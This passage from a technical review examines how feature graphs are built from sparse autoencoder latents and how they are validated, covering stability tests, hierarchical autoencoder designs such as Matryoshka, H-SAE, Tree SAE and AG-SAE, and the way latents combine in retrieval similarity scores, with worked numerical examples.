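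The 302 edges found in every sample connect only 227 of the 131,000 latents. The largest connected group has 98 latents, and its communities are often mixed. Several smaller groups are easier to interpret, such as possessive pronouns, forms of "to be", and negations. Most of the tiny groups appear to be duplicate latents with similar directions, so their edges are stable but probably show only that the autoencoder stored one feature twice.

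The author gives several limits. Each sample has only one shuffled run, so the chance figures are uncertain, and a zero means only that none turned up in 30 runs. The initial screening by correlation can exclude pairs that regression would have linked. Some settings need more testing. Most importantly, all the samples come from one dataset and one autoencoder. An autoencoder that splits or blends features will do so in every sample, so stability doesn't show that the latents are faithful to anything in the model.

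An unstable edge is not necessarily false either, particularly in a small collection. Suppose two latents share 10 abstracts, and a test splits the collection randomly in half and requires at least 5 shared abstracts in each half. The edge passes only if the 10 abstracts split 5 and 5, which happens about 25 per cent of the time, so a rare but real relation would usually fail. It is better to use many samples, report how often each edge appears, and judge rare edges against shuffled edges of similar rarity. Near-duplicates should again stay together, because splitting them up makes a relation seem more stable than it is.

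### Documents the graph has not used

Resampling reuses the documents used to find the edges. A stricter test is to choose the edges on one set of documents and remeasure them on another. Of the 17,000 unrelated pairs that would share at least five abstracts by luck, only about 60 would do so again in a new collection of the same size, and the 17,000 pairs would share one abstract on average. Real relations also weaken, because the strongest edges in any sample are strong partly by luck, but they stay above the chance level.

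The documents used to test the edges should be held out from training the autoencoder as well as from finding the edges. Otherwise a latent may have memorised a group of near-identical documents, and its relations would hold perfectly on those documents but nowhere else. O'Neill and colleagues don't describe splitting their abstracts this way, so we don't know how many of their family edges would appear in new documents.

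An edge that holds on unseen documents from one source may not hold on a different corpus. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* uses the same kind of regression and null calibration as the Gemma study, on general web text and on a biology corpus. It finds some structure shared by both graphs and some specific to one. Neither decoder cosine nor plain correlation explains the graphs well. Corpus-specific edges are valid findings for someone mapping a single collection, but they don't support claims about how the embedding model represents two subjects in general.

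### Concept hierarchies in image embeddings

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of images to train the autoencoders, another 500,000 to build the graph, and a further 500,000 for evaluation. The image embeddings come from CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. Both models represent a whole image as a single vector of 768 numbers, so the results are closer to the document-embedding case than results from inside a language model are.

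An arrow runs from parent to child if at least 90 per cent of the child's total activation falls on images where the parent also fires. This is much stricter than the cut-off of 0.1 that O'Neill and colleagues use. A latent can have several parents. Grandien and colleagues ignore latents that fire on fewer than 20 images, and remove very small groups and latents with hundreds of children. They compare six designs, each with about 6,100 latents, of which 64 are active on each image. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between siblings (children of the same parent).

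| Design | How it differs from the standard one | Latents in the CLIP graph | Sibling overlap, CLIP | Sibling overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | The standard design | 2,120 | 0.024 | 0.095 |
| EWG-SAE | Different sparsity penalties for fixed groups of latents | 974 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| ArchMSAE | Nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 0.023 | 0.071 |
| ActMSAE | Nested values of k | 3,341 | 0.320 | 0.214 |
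| H-SAE | 361 built-in parents with 16 children each | 6,137 | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| MP-SAE | Chooses latents one after another | 0 | no graph | no graph |

MP-SAE has the lowest reconstruction error of the six on both kinds of embedding, but on CLIP no pair of its latents passes the test for an arrow. Once again, we can infer little about the relations between latents from good reconstruction.

Low sibling overlap is consistent with a family whose children fire with the parent but rarely with each other. In ActMSAE's CLIP graph, however, about 1,700 latents, roughly half of the total, have a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. ActMSAE also has the deepest hierarchy, with over 1,100 latents at the third level or below, where most designs have almost none. Some of these deeper latents may be near-duplicates. Grandien and colleagues note that it is hard to automatically distinguish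 very similar latents from redundant ones.

The abstractness score tests whether the arrows point from general to specific. It measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another, weighting each pair of images by the activations. The score is the share of arrows on which the child's images are more alike than the parent's. For example, the images for "tennis racket" should resemble each other more than those for "sport". Random arrows would score 0.5. As a check, Grandien and colleagues applied the score to the official class hierarchy of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and got 0.94.

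TopK scores well here, although it isn't trained to form a hierarchy. ArchMSAE scores close to random. ActMSAE has a clear step from the first level to the second, but little difference between the levels below that.

A high score does not rule out false arrows, though. If a meaningless latent fires on 95 per cent of all images, almost every other latent qualifies as its child, and nearly all of those children have more coherent images than it does. These false arrows would pass both tests. Removing latents with hundreds of children is meant to prevent this. Comparing the children with each other would also reveal the problem, since they would have nothing in common.

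H-SAE (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*) scores near zero on the abstractness test. Its parents and children consistently fire together because the network's structure forces them to, but the parents tend to be more specific than their children. In one example, the parent's images show kitchens and living rooms, while the children's images have no clear connection to these or to each other.

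Grandien and colleagues attribute this to poor child latents rather than to an inverted hierarchy. Another of their results supports this explanation. Two random images have a CLIP similarity of about 0.4, which implies that the averages of two random sets of 20 images have a similarity of about 0.93. Computed the same way from each latent's top images, the average similarity between two latents is 0.85 for H-SAE and between 0.58 and 0.65 for the other designs. Most H-SAE latents therefore seem to respond to a nearly random mixture of images. The zero overlap between H-SAE's sibling latents isn't evidence of quality, because the design selects only one child for each active parent.

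Even a meaningful arrow can connect a parent and child whose activation strengths are inconsistent. A picture with strong evidence of a tennis racket, for example, should also have strong evidence of tennis. Conditional correlation tests this on the images where at least one child fires, using the rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child. The average was above zero for every design, but each design had a substantial number of families with a negative correlation, meaning the parent tends to weaken as the child strengthens. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption.

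The galaxy example shows how it can arise. Let the parent latent, "galaxy", have the direction (1, 0), and let an abstract about spiral galaxies have the embedding (1, s), where s is the strength of the spiral content. Suppose the child latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8), which includes some of "galaxy". An exact reconstruction needs 1.25s of the child and 1 − 0.75s of the parent. When s rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the child's activation rises from 0.25 to 1 and the parent's falls from 0.85 to 0.4, even though the abstract is as much about galaxies as before. If s rises further, the parent's activation reaches zero, which is ordinary absorption. Until then, a graph based only on whether latents fire won't show the problem.

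The main trends were the same for CLIP and DINOv2, even though the DINOv2 embeddings of two random images have a similarity of only about 0.01. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies mainly in how the autoencoders are trained. They also take the similar graph sizes across three random seeds as a sign that the structure does not depend on the training run, but two graphs of the same size can contain different latents. All their scores measure meaning by similarity between image embeddings, not by human judgement.

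### Thesauri and other outside references

O'Neill and colleagues suggest the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, a standard list of astronomical concepts, as a reference for latents and feature families, but they did not carry out the comparison. Doing so would need abstracts tagged with thesaurus terms. The matching could use the method from the single-cell study, which takes the 20 genes with the highest average activation for each latent and uses Fisher's exact test to check whether a known gene group is over-represented among them, with false-discovery control at 5 per cent.

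The same calculation works with abstracts in place of genes. Suppose a thesaurus term applies to 1,000 of 272,000 abstracts, and to 5 of a latent's 20 strongest abstracts. The number expected by chance among those 20 is 0.07, and the probability of 5 or more is about one in 100 million. Even across 3,072 latents and 2,000 terms, about 6 million tests in all, a match this good would rarely occur by chance.

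Once the latents are matched to thesaurus terms, one can count how many edges connect a term to a broader or narrower one. This count also needs a chance baseline, which one can get by shuffling the terms among latents with similar firing rates while keeping the graph fixed. Matching latents to terms by their documents is safer than matching by their labels, because a language model that writes the labels may make them fit thesaurus terms better than the latents do.

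For images, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* compares the latents of vision models with the ImageNet hierarchy and reports that the autoencoders uncover hierarchical structure. ImageNet is a favourable case because its images were selected to fit its categories. The abstracts in a collection are not selected this way, and many of their subjects won't match any single thesaurus term.

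An edge missing from the thesaurus may still be real. In the CLIP graph, one parent for "pool" has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. A thesaurus wouldn't group these, but CLIP learned from captions, where they share the word "pool". Clarke and colleagues found clusters in language models in which latents for different meanings of a word fire together when the meaning is ambiguous. Both patterns reflect the model rather than the subject matter, so a missing thesaurus link is weaker evidence against an edge than a matching link is for it.

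The type of relation tested also matters. The single-cell study tested its latents against biological processes, protein interactions, and lists of which genes regulate which others. It found organised biological knowledge but little regulatory logic. Similarly, a feature graph could match a thesaurus of subjects and still be a poor guide to which methods astronomers use for which problems.

### Judging families blind

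For edges that no thesaurus covers, a language model can judge whether the members of a family belong together, but it may produce a plausible explanation for almost any group. Luminous blue variables, Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models and Lyman break galaxies could pass as "astronomical objects and models named after their properties or discoverers", though they were probably grouped because their abbreviations are similar.

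Explanations can also seem plausible when there is little to explain. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. In many settings, common quality measures and automatic explanations were similar for these autoencoders and for autoencoders on properly trained models. The result concerns single latents, but a family description is made from the labels of several latents, which makes it even easier to find a vague common theme.

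As a control, the language model should also judge randomly assembled families, without being told which are random. Each random family should have as many members as a real one, with similar firing rates and label scores. Its members should also come from the same broad field. If the random families combine exoplanets with string theory, the model can easily reject them, and the real families will look better than they are.

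Suppose the judge rates 85 per cent of the recovered families as coherent, and 60 per cent of the random ones. Assume that it rates every genuine family as coherent, and spurious families as coherent at the same rate as random ones. The share of recovered families that are genuine is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 63 per cent, rather than the 85 per cent one would have reported without the random families.

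A more sensitive version is to replace one member of each family with a similar latent from outside the family and ask the judge to find the intruder. In a family of six, a random guess is right 17 per cent of the time. Over 100 families the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so 30 per cent would clearly be better than guessing, though still poor. The judge should see abstracts rather than labels, in random order, and should be a different model from the one that wrote the labels. People can check a sample of its answers.

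A family can pass this test even if its arrows point the wrong way. To check the direction, one can show the judge abstracts for a parent and a child, again in random order, and ask which subject is broader. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, but always naming the more common latent is a better baseline, because the family algorithm used frequency to choose the parent.

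## Learning the hierarchy together with the features

A graph drawn after training can only connect the latents the autoencoder learned, so it can't restore an arrow lost to absorption. The alternative is to train the autoencoder with parent-child relations between its latents. This may keep the broad latents intact, but the designer has to decide in advance what form the relations can take.

Peng and colleagues found that lost parent features can return in very large ordinary dictionaries. They explain this with families of one parent feature and two children. In their account, a small dictionary has one latent for each family, a medium-sized one has a latent for each parent-child combination, and a large one has separate latents for the parent and both children, so the parent is missing only at medium sizes. Designs with a built-in hierarchy are meant to keep the parent at those sizes too,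 which matters for collections too small to train a large dictionary.

### Nested dictionaries

The Matryoshka design applies the idea of Matryoshka embeddings, whose first coordinates have to work alone, to the latents of an autoencoder. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains several nested dictionaries at once. The first m latents give the reconstruction

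x̂₍ₘ₎ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

and the loss adds up the errors ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖² for several values of m, the largest of which is the whole dictionary. The sizes either stay fixed or change at random from batch to batch.

The galaxy example shows how this discourages absorption. An abstract about spirals has the embedding (1, 1), and the absorbed dictionary reconstructs it with the direction (0.71, 0.71) alone. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "galaxy" latent, with direction (1, 0). The smallest dictionary's squared error on the abstract is 2 if that latent doesn't fire and 1 if it fires at strength 1. When it fires, the remainder is (0, 1), the true direction of "spiral", so the second latent reduces the error most by pointing in that direction.

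However, the smallest dictionary has only one latent for two kinds of abstract, which tilts "galaxy" towards "spiral", as in the earlier example with k = 1. The loss for the whole dictionary partly reduces this tilt.

A Matryoshka autoencoder sorts its latents into broad and narrow groups but doesn't link each narrow latent to a broad one. Researchers still have to infer those links after training, usually from co-activation.

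### A small dictionary under each latent

The H-SAE of Muchane and colleagues makes the arrows part of the network. Each top-level latent has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when that latent fires:

x̂ = sum over the k active parents j of [ fⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ·SAEⱼ(Vⱼx) ]

The matrix Vⱼ reduces the input to four or eight dimensions, the small autoencoder activates one of its 16 or 64 latents, and Uⱼ maps the result back to the full space. The design follows earlier findings that, in language models, the vector for "corgi" is roughly the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. A second loss term, weighted a tenth as much as the first, trains the parents to reconstruct the input without their children, to keep them from serving only to turn their children on.

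Muchane and colleagues trained the hierarchical autoencoder on a billion vectors from layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed them better than an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents and showed less absorption. Its latents also depended less on which language the text was in. For an English sentence and its French translation, the sets of the eight strongest latents at the last token differed by 8.4 latents on average, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary autoencoder. Two sets with no overlap would differ by 16. One parent latent for marriage had child latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

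Only one child per parent can fire, which suits a single word better than a document. An abstract that compares spiral and elliptical galaxies needs two children of "galaxy" but would get only one. The design does need little data, though. With 361 parents of 16 children each, the size that Grandien and colleagues used on image embeddings, and k = 16, the average parent would fire on about 12,000 of the 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and the average child on about 750. Those children might not be meaningful, however, since most H-SAE latents on the image embeddings seemed to respond to nearly random mixtures.

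### Children that always fire with an unrelated parent

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes false families in which a child never fires without its parent. The paper defines activation coverage as the share of a child's inputs on which the parent also fires. In one of the paper's autoencoders for the language model GPT-2 small, a parent latent fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". Two of its children fire on more specific expressions of time. A third has perfect activation coverage but fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", on which the parent is only weakly active.

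Another latent fires on 20 per cent of tokens, and Cao and colleagues could find no meaning for it. Its direction is close to the first principal component of the activations. Most of the rarer latents that have a clear meaning count as its children, with perfect coverage.

Both cases come from Tree SAEs, where the network prevents a child from firing without its assigned parent. Cao and colleagues also found the problem in a Matryoshka autoencoder, where an unrelated pair had a coverage of 0.98.

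They therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a simple classifier to predict where the child fires and take its weights as the direction d* of the child's concept. The pair's score is

S = min( d*·d_child, d*·d_parent )

with all directions at length 1. A high score means that both latents help to build the concept. In the galaxy example, the concept "spiral galaxy" has the direction (0.71, 0.71). The parent (1, 0) and the child (0, 1) each have a dot product of 0.71 with it, so the pair scores 0.71. The latent for time points nowhere near the political concept, so that pair scores low.

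The score needs the extra classifier because the decoder directions of a parent and child that reconstruct different parts of an embedding are nearly orthogonal. In the galaxy example, their cosine is exactly 0. Among pairs with perfect coverage, Cao and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary TopK autoencoder. A low decoder cosine is therefore not evidence against a parent-child relation.

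The reconstruction condition is not enough without coverage either. The absorbed pair, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), also scores 0.71, even though its two latents never fire together. Cao and colleagues give a real example in which a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" aligns better with the concept "Monday" than the time latent does.

The Tree SAE arranges latents in two or four layers and gives each one a parent in a lower layer, or none. If the parent doesn't fire, the network sets the child to zero, which guarantees coverage. As in the Matryoshka design, each layer together with those below it has to reconstruct the input, which pushes parents towards their children's concepts. A child under a rarely active parent could easily die, so training regularly moves dead children to parents with a large accumulated error. These moves are based on error, so whether the families become meaningful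 depends on the loss.

On GPT-2, substantially more of its pairs met both conditions than pairs from Matryoshka or ordinary autoencoders did. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3 per cent of the time. But some pairs still violated the reconstruction condition, and Cao and colleagues list a high number of dead latents as a limitation.

### Comparing whole sets of parents

All of these trees allow a child only one parent, which fits many subjects poorly. A latent for transformers in time-series forecasting belongs under both "transformers" and "time-series forecasting", but a tree has to drop one. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes AG-SAE, in which a latent can have up to three parents, or none.

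They test each proposed set of parents P for a child c in two ways. The first test asks whether the parents support the child. All of them must be active on at least 40 per cent of the inputs on which the child fires, and together they must approximate the vector that the child adds to the reconstruction:

S_rep = 1 − avg‖f_c d_c − Σ f_p d_p‖² / avg‖f_c d_c‖²

The averages run over the inputs on which the child fires, and the sum runs over the parents in P. A score of 1 means the parents' vectors add up exactly to the child's, and an empty set scores 0.

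The second test asks whether the child adds anything to its parents:

S_inn = ( E(P) − E(P and c) ) / E(no latents)

E is the average squared error in reconstructing the input from the listed latents, on inputs where the child and all its parents fire. Each latent's contribution is scaled by the non-negative multiplier that minimizes this error. If the child only repeats its parents, adding it does not lower the error, and S_inn is 0. The threshold is low, at 0.0003.

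A set of parents must also beat every smaller set inside it, and every other candidate set of the same size, by a margin of 0.001 on S_rep. An example shows why comparing whole sets works better than judging edges one at a time. Suppose a child with direction (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) fires at strength 1. Parent A has direction (1, 0, 0), parent B has direction (0, 1, 0), and both fire at 0.6. A third latent, C, is a weaker copy of A that fires at 0.4.

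| Proposed parents | S_rep |
|---|---|
| A | 0.36 |
| B | 0.36 |
| C | 0.32 |
| A and B | 0.72 |
| B and C | 0.68 |
| A and C | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.56 |

Scored individually, the three candidates look about equally good, and a cut-off of 0.3 would accept them all. When sets of candidates are compared, A and B together fit best, and adding C, the near-copy of A, makes the fit worse. However, if C were an exact copy of A, the two best pairs would tie, no set would win by the required margin, and the rule would assign the child no parents.

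Shen and colleagues then use the graph to retrain the dictionary. The loss favours the chosen relations. Absorption realignment moves content from child latents back to their parents, and new latents capture what the reconstruction repeatedly misses. They rebuild the whole graph after each cycle and stop when it hardly changes.

Realignment splits the child's direction into parts along its parents and a remainder r:

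d_c = Σ δ_p d_p + r

The absorbed spiral latent, (0.71, 0.71), is the sum of 0.71 times the "galaxy" direction and a remainder of (0, 0.71). On an abstract about spiral galaxies, the spiral latent fires at 1.41 and "galaxy" at 0. Moving the shared part back makes "galaxy" fire at 0.71 × 1.41 = 1 and leaves the spiral latent contributing (0, 1), so the reconstruction is still (1, 1). In a separate experiment on an already trained autoencoder, one such update reduced a standard measure of absorption from 42 to 28 per cent.

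Realignment applies only where the graph already has an arrow, so it is best suited to partial absorption. If the "galaxy" latent never fires on spirals, it fails the 40 per cent requirement, and there is nothing to realign unless another galaxy latent qualifies as the parent.

### What the support test counts as a parent

With a single parent, S_rep can't exceed the square of the cosine between the parent's and child's directions. The ideal "galaxy" and "spiral" latents are at right angles, so they would fail, even though they meet both of Cao and colleagues' conditions. The children in AG-SAE's graph are therefore ones whose directions still contain some of their parents' content.

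AG-SAE consists of four dictionaries, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents, and each reconstructs the input by itself. This probably explains why, on Gemma 2 2B, only 0.33 per cent of its arrows, or about 30 out of 9,200, join two latents in the same dictionary. Latents in one dictionary reconstruct the input together, so overlap between them brings little benefit, whereas a broad latent in one dictionary and a narrow one in another can both represent the same content. Most arrows therefore connect descriptions at different levels of detail. The levels are not strict, since 28 per cent of the arrows run from a larger dictionary to a smaller one.

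### Results on artificial data and on Gemma

Shen and colleagues first tried the method on 24 artificial features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child could be active only when all its parents were. They also listed 32 false relations in advance: 4 linked a child to a feature that merely correlates with it, 12 to an ancestor more distant than a parent, and 16 to a set containing only one of its two true parents.

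AG-SAE recovered all 24 parent sets and rejected all 32 false relations. An ordinary autoencoder also found all 24 features, with perfect reconstruction, but it does not identify relations between them. Tree SAE found only 10 of the features and 2 of the 16 non-empty parent sets. The test was easy for AG-SAE. The data had no noise, and there were 24 features in 24 dimensions, so there was no superposition. The directions of related features were also correlated, as the support test requires.

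On Gemma 2 2B, the final graph contains 30,720 latents, about 65 per cent of them isolated. Of the 7,091 with a parent, 1,670 (23.6 per cent) have two or three. To check the relations, Shen and colleagues took fixed samples and applied three tests:

- Predictive validity: on new inputs, the parents must predict the child's contribution better than no parents, any subset of them, or other candidate sets of the same size.
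- Non-redundancy: on new inputs, the child must reduce the reconstruction error beyond what its parents achieve, by at least 0.1 per cent of the input's squared length.
- Semantic validity: a language model that sees the latents' labels, but not which method produced them, must judge the child a special case of its parents, or of their combined meanings.

The table gives the percentage of relations that pass, with single-parent relations before the slash and multi-parent ones after it. HSAE, a separate design from H-SAE, links four dictionaries and assigns each child feature the parent whose encoder row is most similar to its own.

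| Method | Predictive | Non-redundant | Semantic | All three, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8 / 97.0 | 97.0 / 91.9 | 76.9 / 75.0 | 69.6 |
| Ordinary autoencoders, graph built afterwards | 71.5 / 32.6 | 75.5 / 65.8 | 69.1 / 58.3 | 40.6 |
| HSAE | 92.9 / – | 92.1 / – | 56.9 / – | 51.1 |
| Matryoshka, several parents allowed | 60.4 / 35.4 | 66.3 / 57.0 | 30.4 / 35.0 | 25.4 |
| Tree SAE | 24.6 / – | 24.1 / – | 23.3 / – | 18.8 |

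The gap between 69.6 and 40.6 per cent overstates AG-SAE's advantage. These are the inventors' own tests, and the first two closely resemble the criteria by which AG-SAE chooses its parents, so its relations should do well on them, even on new inputs. The language model's judgements played no part in training, and on that test the lead over the graph built afterwards is smaller, at 8 percentage points for single parents and 17 for several. With 800 relations in each sample, both differences are well beyond sampling error. The language model also rejected most of the Matryoshka and Tree SAE relations, so it was not simply lenient.

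The predictive test also disadvantages designs whose parents and children have separate directions. At the cosine of 0.044 that Cao and colleagues measured, a single parent could predict at most 0.2 per cent of its child's contribution, and the test requires a margin of 0.1 per cent. This partly explains Tree SAE's predictive score of 24.6 per cent, although its semantic score is just as low. Tree SAE had the least absorption of all the methods, 5 per cent against 9 for AG-SAE, so low absorption doesn't guarantee good relations.

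Another experiment separates the effect of choosing parents from the effect of retraining. On one fixed dictionary, Shen and colleagues built multi-parent relations first by choosing each edge independently and then by comparing whole sets of parents. The share of relations that passed both the predictive and the non-redundancy test rose from 31.7 to 64.3 per cent. Retraining the dictionary added another 5.4 points. Building the graph after training therefore achieves most of the improvement on these two tests. The experiment did not test semantic validity, so the effect of retraining on it is unknown.

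Retraining had another benefit, which doesn't depend on the relation tests. For each letter of the alphabet, Shen and colleagues picked the best latent for words starting with that letter, then added or removed it inside Gemma. For 21 of the 26 letters, adding and removing the latent both affected Gemma's answer more with AG-SAE than with an ordinary autoencoder.

### The "appellant" latent

An AG-SAE latent can have several parents, whereas a tree would allow it only one. For example, one latent fires on references to the appellant in a lawsuit, the party that appeals. Its three parents fire on expressions about appellate courts, on forms of "appeal" and "appellant" (including "appeal" in its non-legal sense), and on words for the parties in a case.

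In 4.9 million tokens of text, the child fires 484 times, and all three parents are active on 442 of these, or 91 per cent. The three parents fire together 448 times, and the child fires on 99 per cent of these occasions, but it fires on at most 38 per cent of the tokens where any given parent does. The child therefore behaves almost like a logical AND of its parents, much as the latent for Estonia does in GPT-2.

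The three parents' combined fit to the child's contribution is 0.55. The fit falls to 0.45 with the best two of them and 0.25 with the best one. The best set with a different third parent reaches 0.46. Adding the child removes a further 6 per cent of the error, measured relative to the error with no reconstruction, so the child isn't just a copy of the combination. Shen and colleagues chose this example because its legal vocabulary is easy to interpret, so it illustrates a good relation but doesn't indicate how common such relations are.

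### Whole-document embeddings

AG-SAE also worked on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, where 72 per cent of single-parent and 61 per cent of multi-parent relations passed all three tests. But this experiment used Gemma's activations on each token, not an embedding of each document.

Nobody seems to have published a test of Matryoshka, H-SAE, Tree SAE or AG-SAE on document embeddings, though a small study would be easy to miss. The closest cases use other kinds of data. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) trains a Matryoshka autoencoder without category labels on item embeddings from a recommender system, which, like document embeddings, have one vector per item. Grandien and colleagues' image embeddings have one vector per picture. *CFM* (2026) also uses nested groups, from about 66 latents to 8,192, but on image patches.

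Set comparison would probably be the easiest part of AG-SAE to transfer, since it needs only finished dictionaries and their codes. The main obstacle is having enough data. Shen and colleagues require 192 inputs on which a child and all its parents fire, 128 for fitting and 64 for checking. If the parents cover only 40 per cent of the child's inputs, the child has to fire on 480. The typical latent in O'Neill and colleagues' smallest astrophysics dictionary fires on about 520 abstracts, just enough, but many latents in their wider dictionaries would fire on too few. Since AG-SAE finds nearly all its relations between dictionaries of different sizes, a sensible first trial would be to train two narrow dictionaries, with perhaps 768 and 3,072 latents, and look for each latent's parents in both.

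## How features combine in a similarity score, and what editing them shows

Latents do not affect one another when a decoder adds them into one embedding. They interact when a search engine compares two embeddings, because the dot product multiplies each latent in the query by each latent in the document. A short calculation gives the exact contribution of each pair to the score.

### A dot product as a sum over pairs

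Let q be the embedding of a query and x the embedding of a document. The same dictionary decomposes both:

q = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + e_q

x = b + Σ gⱼdⱼ + e_x

Here f and g are the two codes, and e_q and e_x are the parts that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The offset b includes any average that centring subtracted before training. Multiplying out gives

q·x = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢgⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + [ b·b + Σᵢ fᵢ(b·dᵢ) + Σⱼ gⱼ(b·dⱼ) ] + [ q̂·e_x + e_q·x̂ + e_q·e_x ]

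where q̂ and x̂ are the reconstructions. The double sum has one term for every pair of a latent in the query and a latent in the document. Each term is the product of the two activations and of the dot product between the two directions. If the same latent is active in both texts and its direction has length 1, it contributes simply fᵢgᵢ.

Suppose latent A is for exoplanets, B for atmospheres and C for spectroscopy. The query has A at 0.8 and B at 0.5, and the document has A at 0.6 and C at 0.7. The dot products between the directions are 0.1 for A and B, 0.3 for A and C, and 0.4 for B and C. Leaving out the offset and the errors, the score has four terms:

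| | A in the document (0.6) | C in the document (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| A in the query (0.8) | 0.480 | 0.168 |
| B in the query (0.5) | 0.030 | 0.140 |

The total is 0.818. The shared latent A accounts for 0.48, and pairs of different latents account for the other 0.338, or 41 per cent of the total. Only the query mentions atmospheres, but B still adds 0.17 to the score because its direction overlaps with those of A and C.

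Most pairs of directions in a real dictionary have dot products much closer to zero than these, but across many pairs, small dot products can add up. Suppose a query and a document each have 16 active latents of equal strength and share none of them. If every pair of these 32 directions has a dot product of 0.05, the cosine similarity of the two reconstructions is about 0.46, whereas it would be zero if the directions were all at right angles.

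The offset matters less for ranking. Two of its three terms are the same for every document, so they can't change the order of the results under a plain dot product. The third, Σⱼ gⱼ(b·dⱼ), raises or lowers each document's score by the same amount for every query. With a normalised error of 0.1, the typical error vector is about a third as long as the centred embedding, so the error terms are large enough to reorder documents with similar scores.

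### What a comparison of codes leaves out

One can also compare the sparse codes directly, using Σ fᵢgᵢ as the score. This keeps the shared latents and drops all pairs of different latents, as if all directions were at right angles to each other. It makes a search easier to explain and index, but it can change the ranking. In the next table, a second document has A at 0.7 and latent D, perhaps for telescope scheduling, at 0.8. D's direction is at right angles to the other three.

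| Score | First document (A 0.6, C 0.7) | Second document (A 0.7, D 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of embeddings | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Dot product of codes | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Cosine of embeddings | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Cosine of codes | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The embeddings put the first document ahead by a wide margin, and the codes put the second one slightly ahead.

Whether this is a loss depends on why the directions overlap. The 0.14 from B and C is useful information if the embedding model places atmospheres near spectroscopy because papers on one often concern the other. It is noise if the autoencoder tilted the two latents towards each other, or if the embedding model had too few dimensions to keep them apart. Feature splitting makes the loss worse because, when two near-identical latents share one feature, a query may activate one and a relevant document the other, so comparing their codes finds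 no match.

Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the embeddings, which every latent affects. Adding D at 0.8 to the first document leaves the dot product at 0.818 but lowers the cosine from 0.79 to 0.63.

A latent can therefore contribute to the dot product and still lower the cosine. Removing C from the first document cuts the dot product from 0.82 to 0.51 but raises the cosine from 0.79 to 0.86, because the remaining vector is closer in direction to the query. If the document also contains D, removing C instead lowers the cosine from 0.63 to 0.52. Neither C's activation nor its share of the dot product is enough to predict whether removing it would help or harm the document's ranking. Systems that store embeddings at length 1 have the same problem when they rescale an edited embedding.

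### Searching with latents

Retrieval studies measure how much of a search engine's performance remains after these steps. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* covers both reconstruction and the comparison of codes. The researchers trained autoencoders on SimLM embeddings of about 8.8 million web passages and 500,000 queries from MS MARCO, a standard search collection. SimLM is a text encoder built for search. Each dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the embeddings have dimensions.

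They first searched with reconstructed embeddings, which keep the terms between different latents and lose only the errors. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the first relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place. The original embeddings scored 0.411. The reconstructions scored 0.328 with k = 32, where the normalised error was 0.19, and 0.371 with k = 128, where it was 0.11. The dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues have errors in the same range, so they might also lower a search engine's score by 10 to 20 per cent, though the encoder and the texts are different. With k = 128, the share of relevant passages that appeared in the first 1,000 results fell only from 98.6 to 98.0 per cent.

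The researchers then dropped the embeddings and scored each passage only on the latents it shares with the query. They adapted BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, by putting latents in the place of words. The formula limits how much one strong activation can add, corrects for the total activation of the passage, and multiplies each latent by a weight that is larger for rare latents:

idf = log( number of passages / (1 + number of passages on which the latent fires) )

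In a collection of 10,000 passages, a latent that fires on 8,000 of them gets a weight of 0.22, and one that fires on 100 gets 4.6.

The larger version of this system used about 65 latents per passage and scored 0.368. Reconstructed embeddings with k = 64, which keep the terms between different latents, scored 0.347, so in this case the new weights more than made up for the missing terms. A smaller version with 23 latents per passage scored 0.343 and needed less storage than an ordinary keyword index, which scored 0.183. No version matched the original embeddings. The researchers changed the weights and dropped the terms at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unknown.

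Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, point out that in this test the autoencoder was trained on the same collection that was searched. They trained theirs on general web text and tested it on the 15 collections of BEIR, a search benchmark. Their autoencoder also works at an earlier stage of the encoder, where it decomposes each token's final-layer vector using 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token. They sum the codes over each text, take square roots and apply BM25.

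The evaluation used NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. Averaged over BEIR, the score rose from 0.415 to 0.474 for Contriever, an older encoder, and from 0.521 to 0.526 for Nomic, a more recent one. It fell from 0.547 to 0.500 for an encoder that keeps one vector per token and compares those vectors directly. The same method reached only 0.245 with BERT, a language model not trained for search, so the useful latents come from the retrieval training.

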